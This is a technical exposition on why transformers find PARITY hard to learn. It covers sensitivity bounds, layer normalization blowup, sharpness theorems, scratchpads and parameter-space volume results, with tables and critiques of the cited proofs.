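For PARITY, the ratio is $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, which grows about sevenfold between 100 and 10,000 bits. Hahn and Rofin state the slightly weaker rate $\sqrt{n}/\log n$, which grows fivefold. For the other three functions the ratio shrinks, so longer inputs don't require larger weights or a larger average blowup.

A sevenfold increase is modest. The corollary contains the square of the blowup, so increasing the blowup by a factor of 2.7 at every string is enough. If the blowup stays the same, $C$ has to grow sevenfold, which takes only a small increase in one key-query norm because $C$ depends exponentially on these norms.

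The corollary's inequality places no constraint on models for strings of ordinary length. Blowup is never below 1, and $C$ includes fixed numerical factors that make it very large. For the models that Hahn and Rofin trained in most of their experiments, with 128 entries per vector and two heads, these factors alone make $C$ at least 170,000. PARITY then satisfies the inequality for strings of up to nearly 800 billion bits, whatever the weights and blowup. The corollary is about rates of growth, and Hahn and Rofin list the lack of tight bounds for finite lengths as a limitation of their work.

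### Why MAJORITY needs blowup only near a tie

MAJORITY has a sensitivity of about $n/2$ on strings where the counts of ones and zeros differ by one. The theorem about single strings implies that, if the weights stay fixed, the blowup on nearly all such strings or on their neighbours must grow roughly like $n^{1/4}$, which the average does not show. Strings further from a tie have sensitivity 0, so the theorem places no requirement on the blowup there.

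These two facts are consistent because near-ties become rarer as strings get longer. For odd $n$, near-ties make up about $1.6/\sqrt{n}$ of all strings, which is 16% at 101 bits and 1.6% at 10,001. The squared blowup required for them grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$, so their contribution to the average does not grow.

The theorem gives a minimum, and an actual model may need magnification on other strings too. For example, if bits are written as $+1$ and $-1$, the average of 10,001 random bits is typically about 0.01 from zero. No single flip would change the majority in such a string, but some part of the network still has to enlarge that difference about a hundredfold for the model to give a confident answer.

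### Weights against blowup in trained models

Hahn and Rofin tested whether trained models show the predicted tradeoff between weight norm and blowup. They trained two-layer transformers on each of the four functions at several input lengths. They drew the weight decay at random between 0 and 0.4 and the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005, which produced a wide range of norms and blowups. They discarded every run with a final mean squared error above 0.001, so the comparison includes only models that had learned their function.

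Taking logarithms in the corollary gives a lower bound on the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log C$ and the logarithm of the blowup. Because $C$ depends exponentially on the weights, the parameter norm should trade off against the logarithm of the blowup. For PARITY, the minimum of their combination should also rise with input length.

Both patterns appeared. For all four functions, models with smaller norms had larger log blowups. For PARITY, the whole curve moved outward as the strings got longer, while the curves for the other functions did not visibly depend on length. At 5 bits, PARITY's curve looked much like the rest. At 10, 15 and 20 bits, a PARITY model had a larger parameter norm than a model of any other function with the same blowup.

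Of these two results, only the outward movement is good evidence for the corollary, because rescaling alone can also produce the trade-off. Halving every entry of a vector just before layer normalization doubles the normalization factor and leaves the output unchanged, as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. A model can therefore often shrink its weights and increase its blowup without changing what it computes. This probably explains why even MEAN shows the trade-off, although the corollary doesn't require its blowup to grow.

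In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, blowup rose abruptly but only slightly as the loss fell to zero. Weight decay then reduced the parameter norm, and blowup grew exponentially even though the models had already learned the function. Much of the blowup in a finished model may therefore come from weight decay rather than from learning PARITY.

### What a positive epsilon takes away

Layer normalization restores a faint signal perfectly only if $\varepsilon = 0$. The original definition has no $\varepsilon$, but all the implementations known to Chiang and Cholak add one, which caps the normalization factor at $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The next table shows the result of passing the vector $(s, -s)$ through layer normalization once, twice or three times with nothing in between, using the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, every entry would be 1.

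| Size of $s$ | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

The hand-built PARITY model produces a signal of about 0.00015 at 100 tokens and 0.0000015 at 1,000, so in this simplified setting three passes are enough for both. But for any fixed number of passes, the signal becomes too faint once the input is long enough. Chiang and Cholak saw this in their own model, where layer normalization with $\varepsilon$ above zero lowered the loss, but the loss still grew with length.

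Kövér and colleagues prove that the problem is general. With $\varepsilon$ above zero, the blowup of an $L$-layer transformer is at most $(1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})^L$ on every string of every length. Flipping one bit can then change the output by at most $K/n$, where $K$ depends on the architecture, on $\varepsilon$ and on the allowed range of the parameters. Now suppose that the transformer has to keep its output at least a margin $\xi$ away from zero. Any function that is not constant has some string on which one flip changes the answer. The output must jump from one side of the margin to the other, a distance of at least $2\xi$, so

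$$2\xi \le \frac{K}{n}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n \le \frac{K}{2\xi}.$$

Beyond that length, the transformer cannot recognize any non-constant function with this margin. The result applies equally to FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY, so it cannot explain why PARITY is the hardest of the three to learn.

They also prove that when $\varepsilon$ is above zero, two nearby parameter settings give nearly the same output on all strings, however long. Settings that recognize different functions with margin $\xi$ must therefore lie at least a fixed distance apart, so a bounded parameter space can hold only a limited number of them. This limit does not depend on $n$, whereas the number of yes/no functions on $n$ bits is $2^{2^n}$.

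The limit on length does not matter in practice because $K$ is so large. $K$ includes the maximum blowup as a factor twice, once for the string and once for its neighbour. For two layers and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, that product is about 10 billion, and for twelve layers it is about $10^{60}$. With a margin of 1, the proof guarantees failure only after billions of tokens, even before counting the weights' contribution to $K$. A given model may fail much earlier, since few models will come close to the maximum blowup. Still, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths, and they stress that the impossibility result applies only to sufficiently long inputs.

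The proof also requires positional encodings of limited size. In *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) drop that limit and construct a three-layer transformer that computes PARITY at every length with the same weight matrices and no layer normalization. On most long strings, flipping a single bit changes its output by at least a fixed amount, instead of by at most $K/n$. Its positional encodings do not depend on input length, unlike the fraction $i/n$ in the earlier construction, but they grow with position.

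Suppose that position $i$ carries the number $p(i) = i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1)$ for some function $f$. The average over $n$ positions is then $f(n)$. With $f(n) = n^2$, for example, the first three positions carry 1, 7 and 19, and their average is 9. An attention head that weights all positions equally can therefore give each one $f(n)$, however fast $f$ grows. Two layers also compute a number $a_i$ for each position $i$, which is largest when $i$ equals the number of ones. The last layer uses $a_i f(n)$ as its attention scores, which concentrates attention on that position, and determines whether the position is even or odd. A separate step for the string of all zeros leaves an output of only $-1/(2n)$ on strings with a single one, so even this transformer does not keep a fixed margin on every string.

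The estimates in the proof imply that it is enough for $f(n)$ to grow in proportion to $n^2$. This transformer is therefore consistent with the claim that sensitivity on long inputs requires some large quantity. Its positional encodings are large, and the constant $C$ of Hahn and Rofin includes their size as well as that of the weights.

### Other kinds of normalization

Hahn and Rofin prove their results for standard layer normalization. Conclusions about other designs are mostly inferences from how each one transforms a vector with nearly equal or very small entries.

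RMSNorm and layer normalization are the two most widely used kinds of normalization, according to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025). RMSNorm skips the centring and divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For $(s, -s)$ this equals the standard deviation, so RMSNorm restores a faint signal of this form as well as layer normalization does. But layer normalization turns $(5.001, 4.999)$ into $(1, -1)$, while RMSNorm turns it into about $(1.0002, 0.9998)$. RMSNorm therefore magnifies a vector strongly only when all its entries are small, and never by a larger factor than layer normalization would on the same vector. The bound on magnification should also hold for RMSNorm, because after the centring step its proof uses only the length of the vector.

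Pre-normalization moves layer normalization to the entrance of each attention or MLP block, so the residual connection carries an unnormalized vector around the block. Hahn and Rofin's results do not depend on the placement. We should also expect the same form of bound because the change leaving a block is the original change plus a magnified copy, which again gives a factor of one plus a multiple of the normalization factor.

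The method for producing a confident output is harder to carry out with pre-normalization, because an MLP must cancel most of a vector exactly but receives that vector without its overall scale. Unless the scale is the same for all strings, the cancellation will be imperfect. This suggests that large magnification is harder to arrange in such models, but does not rule it out.

Dynamic tanh changes the argument more fundamentally. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) proposes it as a direct replacement for normalization layers, after observing that the curves of normalization layers resemble a scaled tanh function. It transforms each entry separately:

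$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned parameters. Nothing in this formula depends on the standard deviation of the vector. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the step magnifies a small change by at most $|\alpha\gamma|$ on every input. Bringing the hand-built model's signal at 100 tokens up to about 1 would take a product $\alpha\gamma$ of roughly 6,600 in one layer, or 81 in each of two.

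If this inference is right, a transformer with dynamic tanh has no separate blowup to compensate for smaller weights. All magnification has to come from learned parameters, and as long as these and the positional encodings stay within fixed limits, the effect of one token should again shrink like $1/n$. Reducing the weights increased magnification in the PARITY runs, but it could not do so with dynamic tanh. The first of the four claims would then simplify, since only large parameters could make a transformer highly sensitive on long inputs. Repeating the experiments on norm and blowup with dynamic tanh in place of layer normalization would test this. PARITY should become harder to learn as weight decay increases, provided that the decay also applies to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

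Later replacements probably behave similarly. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* derives the dynamic inverse square root unit, which resembles layer normalization more closely in its treatment of unusually large entries. Faint signals depend on how small entries are treated, though, and this function too acts on each entry alone, without dividing by a standard deviation. Noupa Yongueng and Tembine (2025), in *Holonorm*, return to a function of the whole vector, a generalization of softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, that maps every vector to one of length below 1. Softsign never has a slope above 1. If the vector version shares this property, it cannot magnify a faint signal, and any magnification would have to come from the weights.

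## Why a sensitive solution is a sharp one

Layer normalization magnifies errors in the parameters as much as it magnifies a small signal. Suppose that a transformer stores the parity of $n$ bits as the vector $(s, -s)$, where $s$ is $1/n$ for one answer and $-1/n$ for the other. With $\varepsilon = 0$, normalization turns this into an answer of $1$ or $-1$ at every length. Now suppose that a small error in a bias, a constant vector that the network adds to its activations, shifts $s$ by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is smaller than $1/n$, the sign of $s$ stays the same and so does the output. If $\delta$ is larger, it alone determines the sign, so the model gives the same answer to every string. Half of these answers are off by 2, so the mean squared error is 2.

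| Shift $\delta$ | 10 bits | 1,000 bits | 100,000 bits | 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At any fixed length, a small enough shift does no harm, but any shift, however small, ruins the model on long enough strings.

### The sharpness theorem

Hahn and Rofin prove that something similar happens in every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function. Let $L$ be the number of layers and $d$ the width, meaning the number of entries in each vector. If $d > 12L$ and the output $T_\theta(x)$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, then

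$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty} L_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{2n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The left side is average-direction sharpness, the mean squared change in output when the parameters move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. The right side is the average sensitivity divided by $2n$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For yes/no outputs, the divisor is $n$ instead of $2n$. The bound for PARITY in a wide model is then close to 1, the error of a model that outputs 0 for every string.

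The condition on width is mild. The language model LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, so it meets the condition if its width is above 384, and its width is 4,096.

The bound is positive only for functions whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$. For MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, average sensitivity divided by $n$ goes to zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any sharpness for them.

Easy steps can combine into a function that does meet this condition. Hahn and Rofin show that two nested majority votes can compute PARITY. The first vote checks, at each 1 in the string, whether more than half of all the ones have appeared by that point. The second checks whether this is true at a strict majority of the ones, which happens exactly when the number of ones is odd. In 111, it is true at the second and third ones, so the number is odd. In 1111, it is true only at the last two, which is not a strict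 majority. Each vote contributes an average sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$, and the two multiply to $n$. PARITY therefore has a short description using operations that transformers learn easily, which suggests that description length does not explain the difficulty.

### Why a random nudge removes the sensitivity

The proof has four main steps:

1. With the weights held fixed, an average sensitivity proportional to $n$ requires a large blowup, the product of the largest normalization factors. Some vectors must therefore have almost no variance when they enter layer normalization.
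2. A random change to the parameters also changes the bias just before each normalization step, which adds a random vector to every vector entering that step. The standard deviation stays below a threshold $t$ only if this random vector almost exactly cancels the differences between the entries. Centring removes one of the $d$ dimensions, so the random vector has to land in a small ball in $d-1$ dimensions. The probability of this is proportional to $t^{d-1}$.
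3. The bound must hold at $n$ positions for a string and all its $n$ neighbours, which means about $n^2$ vectors per layer. The power $d-1$ is large enough to outweigh this number. Even with a threshold of $n^{-3/d}$, which shrinks very slowly, the chance that any of these vectors falls below it goes to zero roughly like $1/n$.
4. After the nudge, the blowup is therefore at most of order $n^{3L/d}$. The bound from the previous section then limits sensitivity to about $n^{1/2 + 6L/d}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This grows more slowly than $n$ if $6L/d$ is below one half, which is where the condition $d > 12L$ comes from.

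At a width of 128, halving the threshold in step 2 divides the probability by $2^{127}$, or about $10^{38}$. With two layers, the sensitivity after the nudge grows at most like $n^{0.59}$, again up to a logarithmic factor. The exponentially small term in the theorem covers the rare perturbations that barely change one of the biases.

The last step is to show that a function with much lower sensitivity must give different outputs, which is short for PARITY. PARITY is the product of all $n$ bits, so its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is 1. Let $\lambda$ be the coefficient of that product in the perturbed function $g$. The average sensitivity of $g$ is at least $n\lambda^2$, and the mean squared difference between $g$ and PARITY is at least $(1-\lambda)^2$. If $g$ has an average sensitivity of 100 on strings of 10,000 bits, then $\lambda$ is at most 0.1 and the mean squared difference is at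 least 0.81.

For functions whose outputs are not yes or no, Hahn and Rofin compare the total weight on products of many bits before and after the nudge. Their reason for dropping the 2 contains a slip, because the inequality they use fails when the average sensitivity is strictly between 0 and $n$. Counting products of more than $\kappa n$ bits, for a very small fraction $\kappa$, repairs the argument. These products carry a weight of at least $as_n(T_\theta)/n - \kappa$ in the original function and almost none in the perturbed one, so the 2 is unnecessary here too.

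### The order of the two limits

The theorem takes the limit of long strings first, with the perturbation size fixed, and then shrinks the perturbation to zero. In the table above, this means reading each row to the right before moving down. Taking the limits in the opposite order would give zero for any model whose output at each length varies continuously with its parameters.

We can conclude that the flat region around a sensitive solution shrinks towards nothing as inputs get longer, but not that the solution is sharp at 30 bits or any other particular length. Kövér and colleagues rework the probability argument to show how perturbation size trades off against length. Their bound on the probability of failure contains the factor $\rho^{-(d-1)}$, which longer strings must offset. In a two-layer model, a perturbation half as large requires strings more than 16 times as long for the same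 guarantee.

Hahn and Rofin also state the result using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. They conclude that its entries at the minimum grow without bound as inputs get longer. The order of the limits supports a slightly weaker statement. If the loss rises from 0 to 1 within a distance $\rho$ of a minimum, the curvature must reach at least $2/\rho^2$ somewhere along the way, or 20,000 for $\rho = 0.01$. But the loss could be flat at the minimum and rise steeply close by. For an optimizer with a finite step size, the distance to the steep rise probably matters more than the curvature at the minimum.

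This argument depends on $\varepsilon = 0$. With the positive $\varepsilon$ of standard software, average sensitivity grows at most like $\log n$ for fixed weights, so the right-hand side of the theorem is zero or negative. The left-hand side is also zero, by the result of Kövér and colleagues on nearby parameter settings. For an ordinary trained model, the theorem is therefore an idealization that can guide us only when the strings are short enough for the normalization factors to stay well below their cap.

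### Sharpness in trained models

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN to see whether the predicted pattern appears at ordinary lengths. The models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and were the same size as those in the experiment on weight norm and blowup. The researchers trained each model on one function at one length between 4 and 30 bits, with ten random starts for each combination. They used AdamW to minimize squared error over 10,000 steps, on batches of 1,024 random strings. As before, they discarded every run with an error above 0.001.

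Training could cover at most 1% of the 30-bit strings, so the PARITY models that passed this test at that length had learned the rule rather than memorized the answers.

To measure sharpness, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each parameter and recorded the mean squared change in output. They then fitted a straight line to sharpness against length.

| Function | Increase in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation with length |
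|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | $-0.00002$ | $-0.07$ |

Sharpness rose 28 times as fast for PARITY as for MAJORITY, and about 800 times as fast as for FIRST. At 30 bits, it was already close to 1 for PARITY but orders of magnitude lower for the other functions.

This is strong evidence that trained PARITY models are fragile, but weaker evidence for the mechanism in the proof. In the proof, the threshold for the standard deviation can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/(4L)}$, which is $n^{-1/8}$ for two layers. The argument applies only once this threshold is smaller than the noise, and for noise of 0.02 that takes strings of about 40 trillion bits. Either the proof is extremely loose or something else makes these models sharp at 30 bits. One possible cause is that solutions for short strings may rely on precise cancellation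 between weights.

The size of the noise also complicates the comparison with the theorem. In a network of 250,000 parameters, noise of 0.02 on each adds up to a distance of about 10, which is too large to treat as infinitesimal. Noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights proportionally more than large ones. Since layer normalization often allows a model to shrink some weights without changing its output, two models that compute the same function can get different sharpness scores.

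The selection of runs could also affect the result. The data exclude minima too sharp for AdamW to settle in, so the figures for PARITY may be too low.

Hahn and Rofin also tried longer strings, for which training on PARITY was no longer feasible. They reduced the models' width to 4 to save computation. Sharpness increased with length for MAJORITY but showed little trend for FIRST and MEAN. The increase for MAJORITY agrees with its growing average sensitivity, though the theorem does not predict it. A width of 4 is also far below the 25 that the theorem requires for two layers.

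### The PARITY training curve

Hahn and Rofin also tracked sharpness in the 39 runs on 25-bit PARITY where they tracked blowup. Sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, at every strength of weight decay they tried.

Sharpness should jump when any model starts to distinguish strings, because noise in the parameters has little effect on a model that gives nearly the same output for every string. For PARITY, sharpness declined again after the jump but settled well above the level that models of less sensitive functions reach quickly. A large gap remained even after 100,000 steps without weight decay.

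Blowup is also a poor predictor of sharpness at this length. After the jump, weight decay made blowup grow exponentially, but sharpness did not follow that growth. The theorem does not imply that it should, because its proof only requires blowup to be necessary for sensitivity on very long strings. At 25 bits, a model can be sensitive with little blowup.

Models trained without weight decay eventually became less sharp than those trained with it. This may be because the weights stay larger without weight decay, so noise of a fixed size is smaller relative to them.

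### PARITY in small steps

Transformers learn PARITY much more easily with a scratchpad, where they write down intermediate results before giving the final answer. For the string 1011, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where each entry is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. Each new entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string, so the average sensitivity of each step is 2 at every string length.

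Hahn and Rofin prove that this works for any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, and a fixed number of bits can encode both. Each step's sensitivity therefore stays bounded however long the input is, and the theorem no longer gives a positive bound on sharpness.

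The lack of a lower bound on sharpness does not show that solutions are flat, so they also measured sharpness. They trained a small encoder-decoder transformer of width 32 to write out the running parity. Sharpness stayed low for inputs of up to about 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length.

The task is the same in both cases, so PARITY forces sharpness only when the model must compute the answer in a single pass. Hahn and Rofin speculate that the limitation applies to any differentiable computation that runs in parallel with bounded depth, and that letting the number of steps grow with the input removes it.

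However, the scratchpad changes more than sensitivity, because the model also receives the correct answer for every intermediate step during training. The lower sharpness fits the theory, but this extra supervision may account for part of the easier learning.

Low sharpness at each step also does not guarantee a correct final answer, because one error makes every later entry wrong until another error cancels it. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of error, the final parity of a 300-bit string would be correct only about 77% of the time.

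### Consequences for longer inputs

Length generalization is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in the training data. Hahn and Rofin conclude that, for a sensitive function, this requires matching the ideal solution exactly. Some parameter setting may compute PARITY at every length, but even a slight random deviation from it causes failure on long enough strings.

The table at the start of this section shows why more training on short strings may not help. A shift of 0.0001 has no effect on the outputs for 1,000 bits, so training on such strings cannot correct it, but the same shift makes the model fail on 100,000 bits. The optimizer will stop somewhere in the flat region for the training lengths, and the flat region for longer strings is only a small part of that region.

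This argument treats the remaining error as random, but training errors have a structure, and some might leave the function intact at all lengths. The result therefore applies to typical deviations and does not rule out that a particular training method avoids the harmful ones.

The theorem implies no such obstacle for MAJORITY. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine kinds of positional encoding. At least one combination solved MAJORITY on the larger inputs, but none solved PARITY.

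In a separate experiment with training and test strings of the same length, PARITY models failed to fit even their training data. Since transformers can express PARITY, Altabaa and colleagues interpret the failure as an optimization barrier. One would expect this failure if sensitive solutions are hard to reach, but it does not show that sharpness is the reason. It also means that models can fail on strings much shorter than those for which the theorem makes a prediction.

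They also compared the sensitivity theory with their results on other tasks. It was correct for six of the nine tasks they applied it to when training and test lengths matched, and for five of six in length generalization. Whenever it was wrong, the models had failed at a low-sensitivity task, such as adding binary numbers. High sensitivity may therefore be sufficient to make a task hard, but it is not necessary. PARITY was the only task the theory predicted to be hard, so these results test whether high sensitivity is sufficient on only one function.

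### Causal models, finite lengths and training

Hahn and Rofin note that they lack tight finite-length bounds and results on training dynamics, and that their results cover only functions with a single output and apply only to encoders.

The restriction to encoders matters because most language models are decoders with causal masking, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The sharpness theorem does not seem to have been extended to such models yet. The step about small variance should carry over, since it concerns one vector at a time. The bound on sensitivity is harder to extend, because early positions average over few tokens. With equal scores in two causal layers, the first token has a weight of about $(\log n)/n$ at the last position, compared with $1/n$ without masking. At 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0075 instead of 0.001. The weights still add up to one,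 so masking shifts influence towards early tokens without increasing the total. This makes a similar theorem plausible, although scores that depend on the tokens would need a separate argument.

For a single layer, masking makes no difference, because the last position can attend to every token. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer without layer normalization has an average sensitivity of at most $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, however large its fixed weights are. Each entry of a head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The model's answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree, and a known theorem limits how often flipping one bit can change such a sign. This model cannot compute PARITY, so there is no solution whose sharpness could be measured.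 One layer can compute MAJORITY, which has an average sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

*Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that if a ratio of polynomials processes the attention layer's output, the number of heads multiplied by the degree of that ratio must grow in proportion to the length of the input for the transformer to compute parity. Using longer vectors does not remove this requirement.

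PARITY becomes possible under causal masking with four layers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct such a transformer without layer normalization, using positional encodings that grow like a power of the position. The sharpness theorem doesn't cover this construction because it requires the constant $C$ to stay bounded, but the construction still looks fragile. One head must attend to position $k$, where $k$ is the number of ones it is counting, and it finds this position by comparing values of $1/i$. Near position $k$, neighbouring values differ by only about $1/k^2$. Their formula for the scores implies that with $k = 100$, a relative error of 0.002% in one weight would move the head's attention to the next position, which has the opposite parity. A sturdier construction may exist.

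Most mathematical results on training itself cover easier versions of the problem. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) analyses how a transformer learns PARITY with intermediate steps (a scratchpad). It proves that by the end of the first phase of training, the attention layer has transformed the data so that the rest of the model can separate the two answers. This result helps explain why training succeeds with a scratchpad, whereas Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows only that a scratchpad removes an obstacle. The 2025 result does not show that training must fail without a scratchpad.

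## How little of parameter space sensitive functions occupy

The sharpness theorem describes the loss landscape near a parameter setting that computes a sensitive function. A separate argument, which doesn't depend on sharpness, concerns how much of parameter space such settings fill. If they fill almost none of it, a random initialization will almost never land on one.

Hahn and Rofin note that their proof of the sharpness theorem implies that highly sensitive transformers can occupy only a small volume of parameter space. Kövér and colleagues prove a theorem about this volume directly, using a finer measure than average sensitivity.

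### From average sensitivity to the sensitivity profile

The new measure is the first entry of the sensitivity profile, the number of strings with sensitivity zero.

| Function | Average sensitivity at 101 bits | Strings with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 101 | none |
| Sparse parity (parity of $m$ chosen bits) | $m$ | none |
| FIRST | 1 | none |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | about 84% |

By average sensitivity, MAJORITY looks harder than FIRST, but the profile reverses this order.

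### The theorem and its proof

Take a transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, and draw its parameters uniformly from a bounded region. The positional encodings are not part of the draw and have limited size. A yes or no counts only if the output is at least a margin $\xi$ away from zero. Then, with probability one, the transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. A set of zero volume also has probability zero under a normal distribution, so the result carries over to the normal distributions common in practice.

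The proof has five steps:

1. Fix one string of length $n$ and draw the parameters from a small cube. The random biases make very small variances unlikely, as in the proof of the sharpness theorem. The chance that any normalization factor exceeds $n^{\zeta/(2L)}$ on the string or its $n$ neighbours is at most of order $n^{2 - \zeta(d-1)/(2L)}$, where $\zeta$ is a number just below 1.
2. If no factor exceeds that limit, the blowup on each of these strings is at most of order $n^{\zeta/2}$. The effect of a flip is at most a constant times $1/n$ times two such blowups, or $n^{\zeta - 1}$, which shrinks to zero. Once it is below $2\xi$, no flip can carry the output across the margin, so the string has sensitivity zero.
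3. Small cubes of one size cover the whole parameter region. The bound holds in each cube, so it also holds for a draw from the whole region.
4. Now pick $n^{(d-1)/(2L) - 5}$ strings. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is roughly $n^{-3}$.
5. The sum of $n^{-3}$ over all lengths is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum almost surely occur only finitely often. Almost every transformer therefore has a last length at which it falls short of the required number.

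### Which functions have zero volume

A typical transformer cannot match a function on long inputs if the function has fewer strings of sensitivity zero than the theorem requires. PARITY, all sparse parities and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity zero, so the parameter settings that compute them at every length have zero volume. Hand-built PARITY transformers can still exist, because a single point in parameter space has zero volume.

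The theorem does not cover positional encodings that grow with position, such as those in the four-layer PARITY transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, although that model's encodings stay small enough to implement at practical lengths. How much volume PARITY occupies with such encodings remains open.

MAJORITY has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, far more than the theorem requires. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the parameter settings that compute it have positive volume, and note that transformers learn it reliably.

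However, their own proof seems to contradict this conjecture. Its first three steps apply to any string, including one where ones outnumber zeros by a single bit. On long strings like this, a random transformer almost certainly gives nearly the same output before and after a flip that changes the majority. The probability that it computes MAJORITY at length $n$ with the required margin therefore goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the parameter settings that compute MAJORITY at every length have zero volume too. As with $\varepsilon$ above zero, much the same reasoning applies to every function that is not constant on long strings.

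The first three steps also seem to show that the number of strings with sensitivity zero grows exponentially with their length $n$. Kövér and colleagues found evidence of this in experiments but proved only polynomial growth. If each string has sensitivity zero with probability close to one, then the expected share of strings with sensitivity zero is also close to one. When $d > 6L + 1$, the remaining share shrinks fast enough with $n$ for the Borel–Cantelli lemma to apply, so almost every transformer has sensitivity zero on more than half of all $2^n$ strings for every sufficiently large $n$.

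Zero volume therefore does not distinguish PARITY from functions that transformers learn well. Comparing how quickly each function's volume shrinks as strings get longer would be useful, but the proof gives only upper bounds on these volumes.

### Why transformers can still learn FIRST

FIRST, which outputs one particular bit of its input, fits this theory poorly. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, transformers learned this kind of task almost perfectly on strings of up to 700 bits, even when 10% to 30% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fell below 75% accuracy on the longer strings.

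The theorem of Kövér and colleagues uses one fixed region of parameters for all string lengths. It therefore does not allow for the larger attention scores that a model can develop when trained on longer strings. Hahn and Rofin's bound on average sensitivity does allow for them in the first layer. At a single length, any function that a transformer can compute with some margin takes up a positive volume of parameter space, including 20-bit PARITY and 100-bit FIRST. If one setting computes the function with a margin and none of its vectors has zero variance, all settings close enough to it compute the same function.

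Kövér and colleagues do not estimate the length at which their asymptotic result begins to hold. Their formula implies a minimum length, since there are only $2^n$ strings of length $n$ and a transformer cannot have more strings of sensitivity zero than that. With a width of 512 and six layers, the exponent is $511/12 - 5$, or about 37.6. The required number of sensitivity-zero strings, $n^{37.6}$, exceeds $2^n$ at every length from 2 to 311 bits, so "sufficiently large" must mean at least 312 bits.

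| Width | Layers | Exponent | Required number exceeds $2^n$ up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 26.8 | 205 bits |
| 512 | 6 | 37.6 | 311 bits |
| 4,096 | 32 | 59.0 | 534 bits |

The theorem may not hold until strings are much longer than this, because the constants in the proof grow exponentially with the size of the attention weights. The guarantee is stronger for wider models, but it cannot apply until the strings are longer still.

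Even where the theorem holds, its polynomial bound could be impossible to notice. For a width of 128 and two layers, the bound requires about $10^{76}$ of the roughly $10^{211}$ strings of 700 bits to have sensitivity zero. A model could get FIRST wrong near all of these strings and still pass any test on random inputs.

### Random transformers in experiments

Experiments can measure the bias at ordinary input lengths, where the theorem gives no information. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the weights of transformers and LSTMs uniformly between $-10$ and 10, and estimated the average sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on 20-bit strings. If every function were equally likely, average sensitivity would cluster around 10. Most of the transformers had very low average sensitivity. The LSTMs had higher values, but still lower than those of random functions.

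The gap was smaller with Xavier initialization, a common method that draws smaller weights for wider networks. Both kinds of network then had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still somewhat lower.

Kövér and colleagues measured whole sensitivity profiles on 100-bit strings. They tried four ways of drawing the weights: uniformly between $-1$ and 1, from a standard normal distribution, and with a uniform and a normal version of Xavier initialization. For each method, they built 500 transformers with two to six layers and widths from 16 to 1,024, and tested them on samples of 10,000 strings. With all four methods, the great majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero.

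These results show a strong bias, but they do not test the theorem. For 38 of the 80 possible combinations of layers, heads and head size, the theorem's required number is larger than the number of 100-bit strings. The models also used a small positive $\varepsilon$, whereas the theorem assumes $\varepsilon = 0$.

Kövér and colleagues show that low sensitivity distinguishes random transformers from most functions. They consider a random yes/no function, which gets its answer for each string from a separate fair coin toss. A string of length $n$ then has sensitivity zero with probability $2^{-n}$, because all $n$ neighbours must match it. Among the $2^n$ strings, the expected number with sensitivity zero is one, and the chance of at least one is about $1 - 1/e$, or 0.63. For a random transformer, that chance is one at large lengths.

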